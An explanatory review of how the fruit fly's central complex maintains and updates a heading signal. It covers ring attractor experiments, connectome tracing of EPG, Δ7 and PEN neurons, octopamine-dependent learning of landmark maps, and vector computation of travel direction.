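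Seelig and Jayaraman (2015), in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, held flies by the head under a microscope and let them walk on a ball. The flies' movements rotated a scene on the surrounding light panels, much as it would turn around a freely walking fly. According to *Spatial Navigation and the Central Complex*, activity rose in about five or six of the 16 wedges at a time. This bump of activity moved around the ring as the fly turned, following landmarks when they were visible and the fly's own movements in darkness. It persisted when the fly stood still in the dark.

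A ring attractor would produce a persistent bump, but so would other mechanisms. The EPG neurons might copy the bump from another network that stores the heading. Each neuron might keep itself active through its own ion channels, without input from its neighbours. The bump might also be a slowly fading trace of an earlier visual input.

### Competing bumps made with light

To distinguish between these possibilities, Kim, Rouault and colleagues imposed false headings on the compass (*Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, 2017). They used tethered flies that were beating their wings, and whose EPG neurons contained both a calcium sensor and a light-sensitive channel. A laser scanned the ellipsoid body in alternating lines, some to image it and others to excite a chosen spot.

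When the team excited a new spot, a bump grew there while the original one shrank and disappeared. After the stimulation stopped, the new bump settled at a normal size, then stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly away. Changing the EPG neurons' activity changed the stored heading, so these neurons cannot merely copy a heading stored elsewhere. The persistence of the artificial bump is also evidence against the idea that the bump is a fading trace of what the fly saw.

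To test whether the original bump had disappeared only because the new one cut off its sensory input, the team excited two spots at once, holding one at a fixed laser power and raising the power at the other. Above a certain power, the second spot always suppressed the first, even though the laser was still exciting the first directly. The EPG neurons must therefore suppress one another, either directly or through other cells.

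Mutual suppression alone does not make a ring attractor. In a simple winner-take-all network, positions compete but neighbours do not excite one another, so a bump should sometimes vanish and reappear at a distant position. In the flies, the artificial bump drifted gradually through neighbouring positions, as expected if neighbours excite one another. This drift probably did not reflect the fly's turning, because the bump hardly followed turns during tethered flight in darkness.

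Kim, Rouault and colleagues then compared two kinds of ring attractor. Their "global" model used cosine-shaped connections, as in the equation above, and their "local" model combined narrow excitation with flat inhibition. Both could maintain a single bump of the observed width, about 90° at half its height. The models therefore made different demands on the wiring while explaining the same ordinary behaviour:

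| Model | Excitation between positions | Inhibition between positions |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | None between neighbours | Equal for all other positions |
| Global ring attractor | Broad, weakening gradually with angle | Increases gradually to a maximum at 180° |
| Local ring attractor | Only between close neighbours | Roughly equal at all larger angles |

Global and local ring attractors differ in how much input it takes to move the bump to a distant position. In the eight-neuron example, which is global, the final bump leaves a neuron 90° away with a total input of 0 and one 180° away with −10. Moving the bump 180° would therefore take much stronger input than moving it 90°. In a local model, both moves take about the same input.

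The team first held the bump at one small spot, then excited another spot 90° or 180° away and found the lowest laser power that made the bump jump. Both distances required similar power. "Inhibition of the network seemed uniform," Jayaraman told the Simons Foundation (*In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation*, 2017).

Finding no significant difference between the distances does not prove that they are equal, but the input needed was also weaker than the global model predicted and close to the local model's prediction. A separate experiment, in which a visible bar suddenly changed position, also favoured the local model. The bump usually slid to its new place after short shifts and more often jumped after long ones. The local model reproduced this mix of slides and jumps with realistic input strengths, but the global model did not.

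These experiments measured the effective connections, meaning the total influence of one part of the ring on another by any route. They could not identify which cells carry this influence. The evidence for flat inhibition also depends on the models' assumptions, including that visual input excites the EPG neurons overall.

### Which cells might supply the connections

Anatomists had inferred the wiring mainly from seeing which branches overlapped under a light microscope. An earlier study had described the EPG branches in the ellipsoid body as only receiving signals. If that were right, neighbouring EPG neurons could excite one another there only through other cells, such as PEN neurons, which shift the bump during turns, or PEG neurons, which carry signals from the bridge back to the ellipsoid body.

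*The head direction circuit of two insect species* traces the two main candidates for the source of this inhibition to earlier models. One model used Δ7 neurons, which link distant compartments of the bridge, and another used ring neurons, whose branches run around the ellipsoid body. *Global inhibition in head-direction neural circuits* later modeled both versions, and each produced the bump. A working model therefore could not show which cells provide the inhibition in the fly.

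If the mechanism relies on Δ7 neurons, EPG neurons in one part of the bridge should excite Δ7 neurons, and those Δ7 neurons should inhibit EPG neurons that represent distant headings. Light microscopy had suggested this arrangement, and stimulating Δ7 neurons was known to inhibit EPG neurons, but neither result established that the two types are connected by direct synapses.

### Tracing selected cells in a whole-brain image

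Turner-Evans, Jensen and colleagues (2020), in *The neuroanatomical ultrastructure and function of a biological ring attractor*, looked for these connections in electron-microscope images of a whole fly brain. They traced several neurons of each type already suspected of belonging to the compass: EPG, PEG, Δ7, two kinds of PEN neuron and one class of visual ring neuron. They traced these cells fully only in selected parts of the ellipsoid body and bridge, but expected the connections there to be typical because each type repeats a regular pattern around the ring.

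People traced the neurons by hand, and at least two team members worked on every neuron used in the analysis. They counted a contact as a chemical synapse only if it had a release site with vesicles and at least two of the other usual signs. The images did not show electrical synapses.

The team marked every synapse between the traced neurons, then estimated how many of those neurons' partners they had identified. They identified the sending cell for about 60% of the inputs in the ellipsoid body and bridge, and the receiving cell for about 40% of the outputs across all the regions they studied. The remaining synapses connected to neurons they had not traced.

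The gaps matter little for connections between two fully traced neurons, but 40% of the inputs are unidentified, so other cell types could also excite or inhibit the compass.

### Excitation and inhibition in the traced circuit

EPG neurons in the same wedge of the ellipsoid body synapse onto one another, so the earlier description of their branches there as purely receiving was wrong. These connections give the circuit a direct route for the local excitation that ring attractor models require. EPG and PEN neurons also synapse onto each other within the ellipsoid body, forming short loops in addition to the longer ones through the bridge.

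The tracing also showed that PEG neurons, which receive strong input from EPG neurons in the bridge, send signals back to the EPG neurons through PEN2, the second kind of PEN neuron. Modellers had suggested that PEG neurons help the bump persist by exciting EPG neurons directly, but the team found no synapses from PEG neurons onto EPG neurons in the ellipsoid body.

Δ7 neurons matched the prediction well. Each receives input from EPG neurons across much of the bridge and synapses onto EPG neurons in a part where it receives little EPG input. An active group of EPG neurons can therefore drive Δ7 output onto EPG neurons that represent distant headings.

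To determine whether these connections are excitatory or inhibitory, the team sequenced RNA from each cell type they could isolate. For some types, they also used fluorescent probes that bind particular RNA molecules. EPG, PEG and PEN neurons make the proteins needed for acetylcholine, so they are probably excitatory. The visual ring neurons make GABA, and the Δ7 neurons use glutamate.

Whether glutamate excites or inhibits a neuron depends on the receptor. EPG neurons contained RNA for GluClα, a receptor that allows glutamate to inhibit, but the level was not significantly different from that in the brain as a whole. The RNA result is therefore consistent with inhibition but does not establish it. The earlier experiments, in which stimulating Δ7 neurons inhibited EPG neurons, are stronger evidence that the connection is inhibitory.

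The team had not expected Δ7 neurons to make strong synapses onto one another. RNA from these neurons provided only weak evidence of both inhibitory and other glutamate receptors, so the effect of the connections remained unknown. Inhibition between Δ7 neurons could sharpen the pattern of inhibition that reaches the EPG neurons, while excitation could spread it more widely.

Finally, the team compared the wiring with a ring attractor model that some of them had built in 2017, before they knew the synapse counts. They extended the counts from the traced wedges around the whole ring, and the resulting table resembled the model's connections. The comparison supports the model's overall plan, but because they extrapolated most of the ring, it provides little evidence about how regular the real ring is.

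### Blocking the suspected cells

Turner-Evans and colleagues next tested what the traced cells do in living flies. They gave chosen neurons a heat-sensitive protein that blocks vesicle recycling at about 30°C, which stops the neurons from releasing transmitter. They filmed EPG activity at room temperature and again after warming the brain.

Blocking the output of the EPG neurons made their bump disappear. Activity instead rose around the whole ring whenever the fly turned and fell again soon afterwards. In control flies without the block, the bump persisted at the same heat. If the EPG neurons only displayed a heading computed elsewhere, the block would have left their bump intact. Like the laser experiments of 2017, this result indicates that the EPG neurons help to create the pattern they display.

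Imaging EPG and Δ7 neurons in different colours showed that Δ7 activity also forms a bump, centred 180° from the EPG bump. The wiring explains the offset, because Δ7 neurons send their output to parts of the bridge away from the EPG neurons that excite them. If Δ7 neurons supply the long-range inhibition, this inhibition should be strongest opposite the current heading.

Blocking Δ7 output should then have raised EPG activity and widened the bump, or allowed several bumps to form. But the flies still had a single bump of normal width, although it was weaker than in control flies and moved erratically when the fly turned. Δ7 neurons therefore help the bump follow the heading reliably, but they cannot be the only cells that keep it single.

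Ring neurons are the most likely source of the remaining inhibition. The traced visual ring neurons synapse onto EPG neurons, and another class, which the team did not trace, also uses GABA and inhibits them. The control bumps were tracking a visible stripe, so visual input may have helped keep the bump single in the flies without Δ7 output. The experiment therefore does not show whether Δ7 neurons matter more in darkness.

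The wiring from EPG to Δ7 neurons also complicates the case for flat inhibition. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* reports that the synapse counts in the later hemibrain map follow a cosine-like profile, closer to the global model than the local one. This profile is compatible with flat inhibition if ring neurons flatten the total. Turner-Evans and colleagues also suggest that a main role of the Δ7 neurons may be to pass the heading on to other cells.

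Excitation also has several routes, but they are not fully interchangeable. When the team silenced PEN2 neurons, which broke the loop through the PEG neurons, the EPG bump almost vanished in darkness. It returned when the fly could see a stripe. The synapses between EPG neurons were evidently too weak to maintain a normal bump in the dark without PEN2. But PEN2 neurons also connect with the other kind of PEN neuron, so silencing them may have disturbed more than one loop.

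### Why a small ring should have gaps

The standard theory assumes very many neurons, but the fly's compass has only eight or 16 groups of neurons with distinct preferred directions, depending on how one counts them. In such a small ring, the bump should be more stable at some angles than at others. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024) found that almost any disturbance to a ring attractor breaks up its continuous set of resting angles. In a ring of *N* neurons, the bump can then balance at up to 2*N* angles, and it is stable at only half of them.

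A bump in such a network would slide towards the nearest stable angle whenever the fly stopped. Slow turns would not move it, and during faster turns it would speed up and slow down as it passed the stable angles. In *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024) looked for these signs in ten flies walking on a ball in darkness, recording each fly for up to 100 minutes.

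For every pause longer than 0.3 seconds, researchers compared the bump's position at the beginning and the end. In most pauses the bump barely moved, and its positions did not cluster at a fixed set of angles. During turns, the bump tracked the movement closely in several flies, without visibly sticking at particular positions. In other flies it tracked less accurately. Calcium signals are slow and noisy, and walking on a ball with a fixed head may disturb a fly's sense of turning, so the experiment could have missed small irregularities.

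Noorman and colleagues then showed mathematically that a small network can hold the bump at any angle if *J*₁ has exactly the right value. For the equation given earlier, with *n* active neurons, that value satisfies:

1/*J*₁ = 1/4 + [*m* + sin(2π*m*/*N*)/sin(2π/*N*)]/(2*N*), where *m* = *n* − *N*/2

There are *N* − 3 such values. For eight neurons they are about 27.3, 8, 4, 2.67 and 2.16, for bumps of two to six active neurons. The worked example used *J*₁ = 4, so its bump can also rest between two neurons. The bump's activities are 7.1, 10 and 7.1 when it is centred at 0°, and 3.5, 8.5, 8.5 and 3.5 when it is halfway to the next neuron.

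The second set is the average of the original bump and the same bump shifted by one position. As long as the same four neurons are active, the network is linear, so any weighted average of the two resting bumps is also at rest. The bump can therefore stop anywhere between them. When it moves beyond this range, one neuron falls silent just as another becomes active on the other side, and the same reasoning applies to the new group of four.

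Small errors in *J*₁ disrupt this handover. Suppose *J*₁ is 4.4, which is 10% too large, and τ is 0.1 seconds, the value Noorman and colleagues used. Their formulas then give eight stable angles, each centred on one neuron. A turning signal that would normally move the bump at less than about 18° per second would leave the bump stuck near one of these angles.

For a given ideal value of *J*₁, the acceptable range grows in proportion to the number of neurons in the ring, and so does the resistance to random noise. A ring of eight neurons must therefore be tuned eight times as precisely as a ring of 64. Large networks also need tuning, because irregular connections can give them preferred angles.

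The mathematics uses cosine-shaped connections, although the 2017 laser experiments gave evidence against that profile. This mismatch is less serious than it seems, because Noorman and colleagues also found well-tuned small networks with other connection profiles. A bigger problem is that nobody has measured whether the fly's connections are tuned precisely enough. The real compass also drifted less than the noisy model, possibly because properties of individual neurons help to stabilise it.

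Experience could adjust the excitation at the synapses that EPG neurons make onto one another. In a Caltech doctoral thesis, Vafeidis describes a model of the fly compass that learns to track heading in darkness and develops connections much like the real ones. The wiring diagram alone cannot show whether a fly learns this way.

### Which ring attractors remain possible

The experiments and the tracing make a strong case for some form of ring attractor. They rule out a compass in which the EPG neurons only copy a heading stored elsewhere, and they show that Δ7 neurons are not the only source of inhibition. A simple winner-take-all network fits the bump's gradual drift poorly. Individual EPG neurons may still help sustain their own activity, since they contain RNA for several voltage-sensitive channels.

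Later modelling supports the idea that the particular connections matter. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) simulated 155 compass neurons from FlyWire, a connectome of a whole fly brain, and compared the real circuit with rewired versions. One kind of rewiring could replace a neuron's partner only with one of the five nearest neurons, so about half of the connections stayed the same. The real circuit still held the heading better at every parameter setting that the study classed as plausible. Because the simulation had to assume how synapse counts translate into connection strength, it tests the pattern of connections more directly than the physiology.

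Tracing errors also affect models that depend on fine details. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) reports that two reconstructions can differ about as much as two flies do, and that these differences can make trained models of the circuit fail.

A very different mechanism could produce the same bump. *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (2023) describes a model that stores the heading in the relative timing of two pairs of oscillating neurons. One pair projects clockwise around eight segments and the other projects anticlockwise. Together they create a bump that, over longer periods, looks the same as a ring attractor's. Calcium imaging at about ten frames per second might not reveal the fast oscillations. But the traced circuit already contains the excitation and inhibition that a ring attractor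 needs, so this alternative would need evidence of its own.

Even a model limited to EPG and Δ7 neurons has more than one solution. In *From the fly connectome to exact ring attractor dynamics*, Biswas, Stanoev and colleagues (2024) grouped the hemibrain's synapse counts into eight positions and averaged out the irregularities. They then converted the counts into connection strengths using four adjustable factors, one each for EPG to EPG, EPG to Δ7, Δ7 to EPG and Δ7 to Δ7. Some combinations of these factors let the model hold a bump of activity at any angle, and these combinations fell into three classes.

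All three classes reproduce the activity of the EPG neurons, but they predict different activity in the Δ7 neurons. In some solutions every Δ7 neuron stays active, while in others some fall silent, which makes the indirect connections between EPG neurons asymmetric. Turner-Evans and colleagues used imaging to locate the peak of Δ7 activity but did not establish which neurons were silent. Electrical recordings from individual Δ7 neurons at many headings could distinguish the solutions.

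## How turning and landmarks update the fly's heading signal

A stable bump stores a direction, but to work as a compass it must also move by the right amount when the fly turns and keep a constant relation to the surroundings. Rockefeller University's *Scientists identify a neural circuit that rotates a fly's internal compass* explains that the bump, unlike the needle of a magnetic compass, does not point towards a fixed north.

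### Two displaced copies of the bump

In the 1990s, theorists suggested how turns could move the bump in rats. One group of cells would copy the heading signal and become more active during left turns, and another would do the same during right turns. The two groups would send their copies back to the ring shifted slightly in opposite directions. In 2017, two teams proposed that the fly's PEN neurons work this way: Green, Adachi and colleagues in *A neural circuit architecture for angular integration in Drosophila*, and Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*.

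The idea came from the cells' shapes. EPG neurons carry the bump from the ellipsoid body to both halves of the protocerebral bridge, so it appears once in each. PEN neurons carry signals from the bridge back to the ellipsoid body, where their branches fill eight tiles, each 45° wide. Seen from behind, PEN neurons from the left half of the bridge return one tile clockwise of the EPG neurons that supply them, and those from the right half return one tile anticlockwise.

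Suppose the tiles are numbered clockwise and the bump is centred on tile 5, with the same activities as the resting bump in the eight-neuron ring. While the fly walks straight, the PEN neurons on each side return a copy of the bump at 0.2 times its original strength. When the fly turns right, the right-hand copy rises to 0.3 and the left-hand copy falls to 0.1.

| Tile | EPG activity | PEN input, walking straight | PEN input, turning right |
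|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 7.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

On a straight path, the two copies balance and the bump stays where it is. During the turn, tile 4 gets the most input and tile 6 loses half its input, so the bump slides towards tile 4. Inhibition within the ring keeps it from widening. Once the bump reaches tile 4, the EPG neurons there excite the next PEN neurons along the bridge, whose input to the ring peaks at tile 3. The bump keeps moving until the turn ends. It travels anticlockwise while the fly turns clockwise, much as a compass needle swings relative to its case when the case is turned.

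The speed depends on how lopsided the input is. In an idealised ring with cosine-shaped connections, the bump moves at

speed = tan δ / τ, with tan δ = (*R* − *L*) sin 45° / [*D* + (*R* + *L*) cos 45°]

Here δ is the angle by which the total input leads the bump, and τ is the neurons' response time. *R* and *L* are the shares of the input that come from the right and left PEN neurons, and *D* is the share from connections with no displacement. With *R* = 0.3, *L* = 0.1 and *D* = 0.6, the input leads the bump by about 9°. If τ is 0.1 seconds, the bump moves at about 92° per second, or roughly one tile every half second.

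Even if all the PEN input came from one side, the bump in this ring could not move faster than about 184° per second. Flies on a ball can turn at 300° per second, so a real compass needs stronger PEN input or faster neurons than the example. The balance also has to be accurate, because a bump that moved 5% too little would point the opposite way after ten full turns in one direction.

### Recording, blocking and stimulating PEN neurons

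The proposal requires PEN neurons to signal both heading and turning. Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues imaged them in the noduli, a pair of small structures that each receive PEN branches from only one half of the bridge. As flies walked in darkness, activity switched from one nodulus to the other depending on which way they turned. The difference in activity between the two noduli correlated with turning speed (0.65 on average across ten flies) but depended little on forward speed.

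Electrical recordings from 12 single PEN neurons showed the same pattern. On average, a cell fired 5.6 more spikes per second during fast turns towards its own side than during fast turns the other way, although the cells varied widely. Most also had a preferred heading. The spikes came about 123 milliseconds after the peak of the turn, long enough for a fly turning at 200° per second to rotate about 25°. These neurons therefore signal turns that have already begun and probably do not command them.

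Green and colleagues also found the left-right difference in the bridge, in PEN neurons but not in EPG neurons. The difference also appeared when flies that were not turning saw a field of dots drift past as it would during a turn. Visual motion therefore contributes to the turning signal, along with signals from the fly's own movement.

These correlations do not show that PEN neurons move the bump, so Green and colleagues blocked the neurons' output with the heat-sensitive protein that stops transmitter release. They then compared the speed of the bump with the speed of the fly's turns in darkness. On warming, the correlation between the two speeds fell from 0.78 to 0.36 in one fly with the block, and from 0.75 to 0.64 in a control fly. The difference between blocked and control flies held across three genetic lines. When the same flies could see a bright bar, the block did not consistently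 impair tracking, so a landmark can position the bump even when the PEN neurons are impaired.

The block at 32°C was probably only partial. At 34°C the bump became dim or blurred, which suggests PEN neurons help maintain the bump as well as move it.

The team also gave PEN neurons a channel that opens in response to ATP and released ATP onto one or two compartments of the bridge. As expected from the anatomy, stimulating a compartment in the left half made the EPG bumps appear just to its right, and stimulating one in the right half made them appear just to its left. Some flies then turned in the direction that would return the bump to its earlier position.

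It was less clear whether the two cell types were connected directly. In dissected brains, Turner-Evans and colleagues used light to activate one type while imaging the other. Activating PEN neurons reliably excited EPG neurons. Activating EPG neurons with strong light excited PEN neurons, but weaker light sometimes excited them, sometimes inhibited them and sometimes had no effect. The proposed loop might therefore have run partly through other cells.

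### What tracing showed about the two PEN types

Green and colleagues had also found two kinds of PEN neuron that behaved differently. During a turn, PEN1 activity was stronger on the leading edge of the EPG bump, as the mechanism requires, and its left-right difference appeared before the bump began to move. PEN2 activity was stronger on the trailing edge, and its left-right difference appeared only after the bump started moving. In the bridge, the PEN1 bump lined up with the EPG bump, while the PEN2 bump lay almost opposite it.

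One interpretation was that PEN1 neurons start the bump moving and PEN2 neurons stop it. Another was that PEN1 neurons do most of the shifting and PEN2 neurons have a different function. The blocking and stimulation experiments could not distinguish between these interpretations because each genetic line contained both types.

The 2020 tracing by Turner-Evans and colleagues confirmed the predicted loop for PEN1. EPG neurons synapse directly onto PEN1 neurons in the bridge, and PEN1 neurons synapse most strongly onto the displaced EPG neurons in the ellipsoid body. Some compartments of the bridge have one PEN1 neuron per sector of the ring and others have two, but the total number of synapses onto the EPG neurons in each sector is roughly the same. This regularity should help the bump move evenly, although synapse strength could still vary.

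PEN2 neurons have almost the same shape as PEN1 neurons but different inputs. In the bridge, they receive little direct input from EPG neurons and much more from Δ7 neurons, whose activity peaks opposite the EPG bump. If Δ7 neurons excite PEN2 neurons, that would explain why the PEN2 bump in the bridge is also nearly opposite the EPG bump. However, glutamate from the Δ7 neurons would then have to excite PEN2 neurons while apparently inhibiting PEN1 neurons, and the team found no clear difference in glutamate receptor RNA between the two types.

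In the ellipsoid body, the activity of PEN2 neurons closely matches that of the PEG neurons that excite them. PEN2 activity in the bridge would predict a different pattern, so the two ends of a PEN2 neuron may be electrically separate. A model that treats each neuron as a single unit could not represent this separation.

The wiring suggests that PEN2 neurons have a separate job, since they belong to the loop that sustains the bump in darkness. They could still help stop the bump, because their projections are displaced too. Light microscopy could hardly have separated these roles, since it shows two cell types with nearly the same branches in the same places.

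### Why visual input needs a learned map

Small errors in the turning signal add up in darkness, so the bump slowly drifts from the true heading. A visible landmark corrects this drift. When Turner-Evans and colleagues silenced the neurons that carry visual signals to the ring neurons, flies with a stripe in view tracked their heading no better than flies in darkness.

Green and colleagues found that the angle between the bar and the bump of activity usually stayed constant for many minutes in one fly but differed from fly to fly. The correction therefore cannot rely on a fixed rule, such as placing the bump at the top of the ring whenever the bar is ahead. Each fly must establish its own angle, or offset, between the scene and the compass.

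Individual visual ring neurons respond to features in particular parts of the visual field. But each has a ring-shaped axon that synapses onto every EPG neuron (Plitt, Turner-Evans and colleagues, 2025, *Octopamine instructs head direction plasticity*). In the 2020 tracing, one class of these cells, R4d, contacted EPG neurons in preference to PEN1 neurons, with about the same number of synapses in each traced sector. If these synapses were also equally strong, a stripe at any position would inhibit the whole compass evenly and give no information about heading.

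The proposed solution is that experience weakens some of these inhibitory synapses. Suppose a ring neuron responds to a stripe on the left and initially inhibits each of eight groups of EPG neurons with a strength of 1. Whenever the stripe is on the left, the turning signals have put the bump at group 3. Because the ring neuron and group 3 are active together, the synapses between them weaken, perhaps to 0.4, while the others stay at 1. When the stripe next appears on the left, group 3 receives less inhibition than the rest, so the bump tends to settle there, even if it has drifted to group 4 in the meantime.

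After the fly has looked in many directions, each view produces the weakest inhibition at a different place on the ring. According to lecture slides by Abbott (2021), that place should match the position given by the turning signals for the same heading. If experimenters make the scene and the fly's movement disagree, the bump may follow the scene only partly, jump or become unstable, according to the review by Chen and colleagues.

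Turner-Evans and colleagues saw no trough in the synapse counts, but they found signs of one in the activity of EPG neurons. A visible stripe raised total EPG activity in normal flies. When the team blocked the EPG neurons' output, which left them unable to support a bump, the stripe lowered their total activity. This would be expected if a stripe reduces inhibition at the bump and increases it elsewhere. There may still be a trough in the synapse counts outside the traced sectors, or the synapses may differ only in strength.

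Natural scenes make the learning harder because two directions can look alike. *Estimating orientation in natural scenes* (2024) trained a simulated network of spiking ring and EPG neurons on videos of real surroundings. On one path with gaps in the tree cover at both ends, views about 180° apart looked similar. A map learned from such a scene could let the bump settle at the opposite heading unless other features or the turning signals distinguished the two directions.

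### Rewriting the map

Two teams tested the learning hypothesis in 2019. Kim, Hermundstad and colleagues used tethered flying flies whose EPG neurons they could image and activate with a laser. As the visual scene rotated, they used the laser to keep the bump at a fixed offset from it. Afterwards, the bump followed the scene at the new offset. This required no new connections, because every visual ring neuron already reached every part of the compass. They also used a circuit model to show how a fly that has explored only part of a new setting can extend its map to all directions.

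Fisher and colleagues made electrical recordings from single EPG neurons to measure their visual input. A visual cue inhibited each neuron only from certain positions, although ring neurons for all positions contact the cell. Many of those contacts must therefore have been weak or silent. When the flies spent several minutes in an altered virtual scene, the pattern of inhibition changed, and imaging showed a lasting change in how the bump's position related to the scene.

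The laser experiment controlled the position of the bump and so tested whether pairing causes a new map, while the electrical recordings more directly measured changes at the synapses that were supposed to change. Both results fit a rule in which an inhibitory synapse weakens when the cells on its two sides are active together. Neither experiment showed how the ring neuron's terminal, where the weakening probably occurs, could detect activity in the EPG neuron across the synapse.

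### How octopamine links the two cells

In many mammalian synapses of this kind, the receiving cell releases a chemical that signals back to the sending cell. Plitt and colleagues considered this unlikely in the fly compass, because flies lack close equivalents of some of these chemicals and EPG neurons make little of the enzymes needed for others. So they looked for a third cell type that could carry the signal back.

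Researchers put fluorescent sensors for the neuromodulators dopamine and octopamine into ring neurons and imaged flies walking in virtual reality. Dopamine rose mostly during fast turns, and it rose around the whole ellipsoid body at once, so it could not mark a particular heading. Octopamine, which resembles noradrenaline, formed a local peak that followed the fly's heading.

The hemibrain connectome and RNA measurements suggested that EL neurons were the source. Each EL neuron pools input from six to ten EPG neurons in one part of the ring and sends most of its output to nearby ring-neuron axons. EL synapses are so close to the ring neurons' own output synapses that a chemical signal inside the axon would often travel less than 2 micrometres between them. Imaging confirmed that EL neurons have a bump that moves with the EPG bump.

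The team then reduced octopamine production in the EL neurons. The EPG bump still moved when the fly turned, but it followed a visible cue about as poorly as it followed heading in darkness. The PEN mechanism evidently still worked, but without visual correction. However, the flies had lacked normal octopamine for a long time, so the defect could be in maintaining the synapses rather than in learning.

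To directly test whether learning requires EL neurons, Plitt and colleagues repeated the laser pairing and silenced these neurons only during the pairing. They trained each fly on two offsets 180° apart. The bump adopted the imposed offsets when EL neurons were working, but mostly kept its old offset when they were silenced, with an average error of about 90°. That is the error expected without learning, because a fly whose offset stayed 40° from one target would be 140° from the other, for an average of 90°.

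In the reverse experiment, activating EL neurons created a new offset when paired with a visual cue, but not without it. The activation also moved the EPG bump, so EPG activity might still have been needed for the change. The team silenced EPG neurons at the stimulated position and repeated the pairing, and the map still changed. Learning thus seems to require an active ring neuron and octopamine from EL neurons, but not activity in the EPG neurons whose input changes.

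| Activity during pairing | New offset? |
|---|---|
| Visual cue and EPG activation | Yes |
| Visual cue and EPG activation, EL neurons silenced | No |
| EL activation without a visual cue | No |
| Visual cue and EL activation | Yes |
| Visual cue and EL activation, EPG neurons silenced | Yes |

In all of these experiments, the evidence for a change in synapses was the position of the bump. Plitt and colleagues did not measure the strength of individual ring-neuron synapses before and after learning, and they could not rule out a contribution from octopamine acting on the EPG neurons. They also did not establish how the synapses regain strength, though this probably requires visual activity, because most flies kept their offset after six minutes in darkness.

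### The same wiring with different maps

Two flies could have the same connections from ring neurons to EPG neurons and still place the bump differently for the same scene. One fly could also change its map within minutes while every connection stayed in place. A table of connections shows only which maps the fly could learn. Tracing more of the brain would not reveal which one it has learned unless learning leaves a visible mark, such as a difference in the number or size of synapses.

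The PEN circuit is different because much of its function comes from a fixed displacement that researchers can see in the wiring. But how far a given turn moves the bump still depends on synapse strengths. Biswas and colleagues suggest that neuromodulators could tune the compass by rescaling all the connections between particular cell types.

The connectome was still essential to the work on learning, because it showed that EL neurons were in the right place to control it. It also shows that EL neurons rarely contact the ring neurons that respond to the polarisation of skylight, so the link between those ring neurons and the compass may be fixed or may change by some other mechanism. Pairing polarised light with an imposed bump would test whether the fly can learn a new offset for the sky as it does for a landmark.

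## How heading is combined with travel and goals to steer

A fly does not always move in the direction it faces. A crosswind can push it sideways in flight, and it can step sideways or backwards when walking. Even when it moves straight ahead, it cannot steer by heading alone, because the correct turn also depends on where it is trying to go. The central complex combines the compass signal with signals about movement and goals.

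### Bumps as vectors

Movement has a speed as well as a direction, so it can be described by a vector, an arrow with a length and an angle. A row of neurons can represent a vector if each neuron stands for a direction φ and the activity along the row follows a cosine:

activity at φ = baseline + *A* cos(φ − α)

The position of the bump, α, is the vector's angle, and its height, *A*, is the vector's length. The baseline only keeps the activity from falling below zero. Adding two such cosines gives another cosine with the position and height of the vector sum, so neurons can add vectors by adding their inputs.

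Suppose one bump lies 45° to the right of the fly's heading and has a height of 1, while another lies 45° to the left and has a height of 0.5. Leaving out the baselines, eight neurons that add the two bumps would have these activities:

| Direction relative to heading | Bump at 45° right | Bump at 45° left | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.71 | 0.35 | 1.06 |
| 45° right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 90° right | 0.71 | −0.35 | 0.35 |
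| 135° right | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 180° | −0.71 | −0.35 | −1.06 |
| 135° left | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 90° left | −0.71 | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| 45° left | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The forward parts of the two vectors add, and their sideways parts partly cancel. The combined bump therefore peaks about 18° to the right of the heading, at arctan(0.5/1.5), and has a height of about 1.12.

A fly that moves in this direction at a speed of 1.12 has a speed of 1 along the right-hand diagonal and 0.5 along the left-hand one. If the speed along each diagonal sets the height of the matching bump, the combined bump marks the direction of travel. This direction is in compass coordinates because the positions of both bumps depend on the heading. When the heading is 100°, the combined bump lies at about 118°.

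### From a bee model to the fly's travel signal

Stone and colleagues' 2017 model of the bee brain uses this kind of vector addition to explain path integration, in which an insect keeps track of the way home by adding up its own movements. *Spatiotemporal computations in the insect celestial compass* (2025) restates the model's main steps in terms of vectors. PFN neurons, which carry signals from the protocerebral bridge to the fan-shaped body, multiply heading by speed, and a working memory accumulates the results. The fan-shaped body is a wide, layered part of the central complex whose columns, from left to right, represent the directions of a full circle.

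In *Building an allocentric travelling direction signal via vector computation*, Lyu, Abbott and Maimon (2022) found a bump in the fly's fan-shaped body that follows the direction of travel rather than heading. This bump, in the hΔB neurons, often lay at a different angle from the EPG bump. To find out why, they imaged both bumps in tethered flying flies. A bright dot moved like a distant landmark as the flies steered, while a field of dimmer dots simulated travel in one of six directions relative to the fly's body. The angle between the bumps matched the simulated direction of travel. In walking flies the two bumps usually aligned, but they separated when the fly stepped sideways or backwards.

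The wiring suggested how the fly computes this signal. Two types of PFN neuron are relevant, PFNd and PFNv, and each has one population in the left half of the bridge and another in the right. All four populations carry a copy of the heading bump. Their axons project to the fan-shaped body and shift these copies to the left or right by about an eighth of its width, or 45°.

PFNd neurons mainly contact the output end of the hΔB neurons, so their bumps arrive 45° to either side of the heading. PFNv neurons contact almost only the input end. Each hΔB neuron sends its output half the width of the fan-shaped body away from its input, which shifts the PFNv bumps by another 180°, to 135° on either side of the heading. The circuit therefore has two bumps that point diagonally forward and two that point diagonally backward. It needs the backward pair because a bump's height cannot fall below zero,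 so the forward pair alone could represent only directions within 45° of the heading.

Lyu and colleagues then measured the heights of the PFN bumps and found that each grew and shrank with the simulated travel as the vector account requires. The left PFNd bump, for example, was highest when the fly seemed to be moving forwards and to the left. The team then added four cosines, using the measured heights, the angles suggested by the anatomy and no adjustable parameters. The peak of the sum closely matched the position of the hΔB bump.

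The test assumed that all four populations contribute equally. Weighting them by their synapse counts in the hemibrain connectome gave a similarly good match, so the test supports the arrangement of the four vectors but provides little evidence about the strength of each connection. The team also had to assume that PFNd input to the output end of hΔB neurons outweighs the smaller PFNd input to their dendrites.

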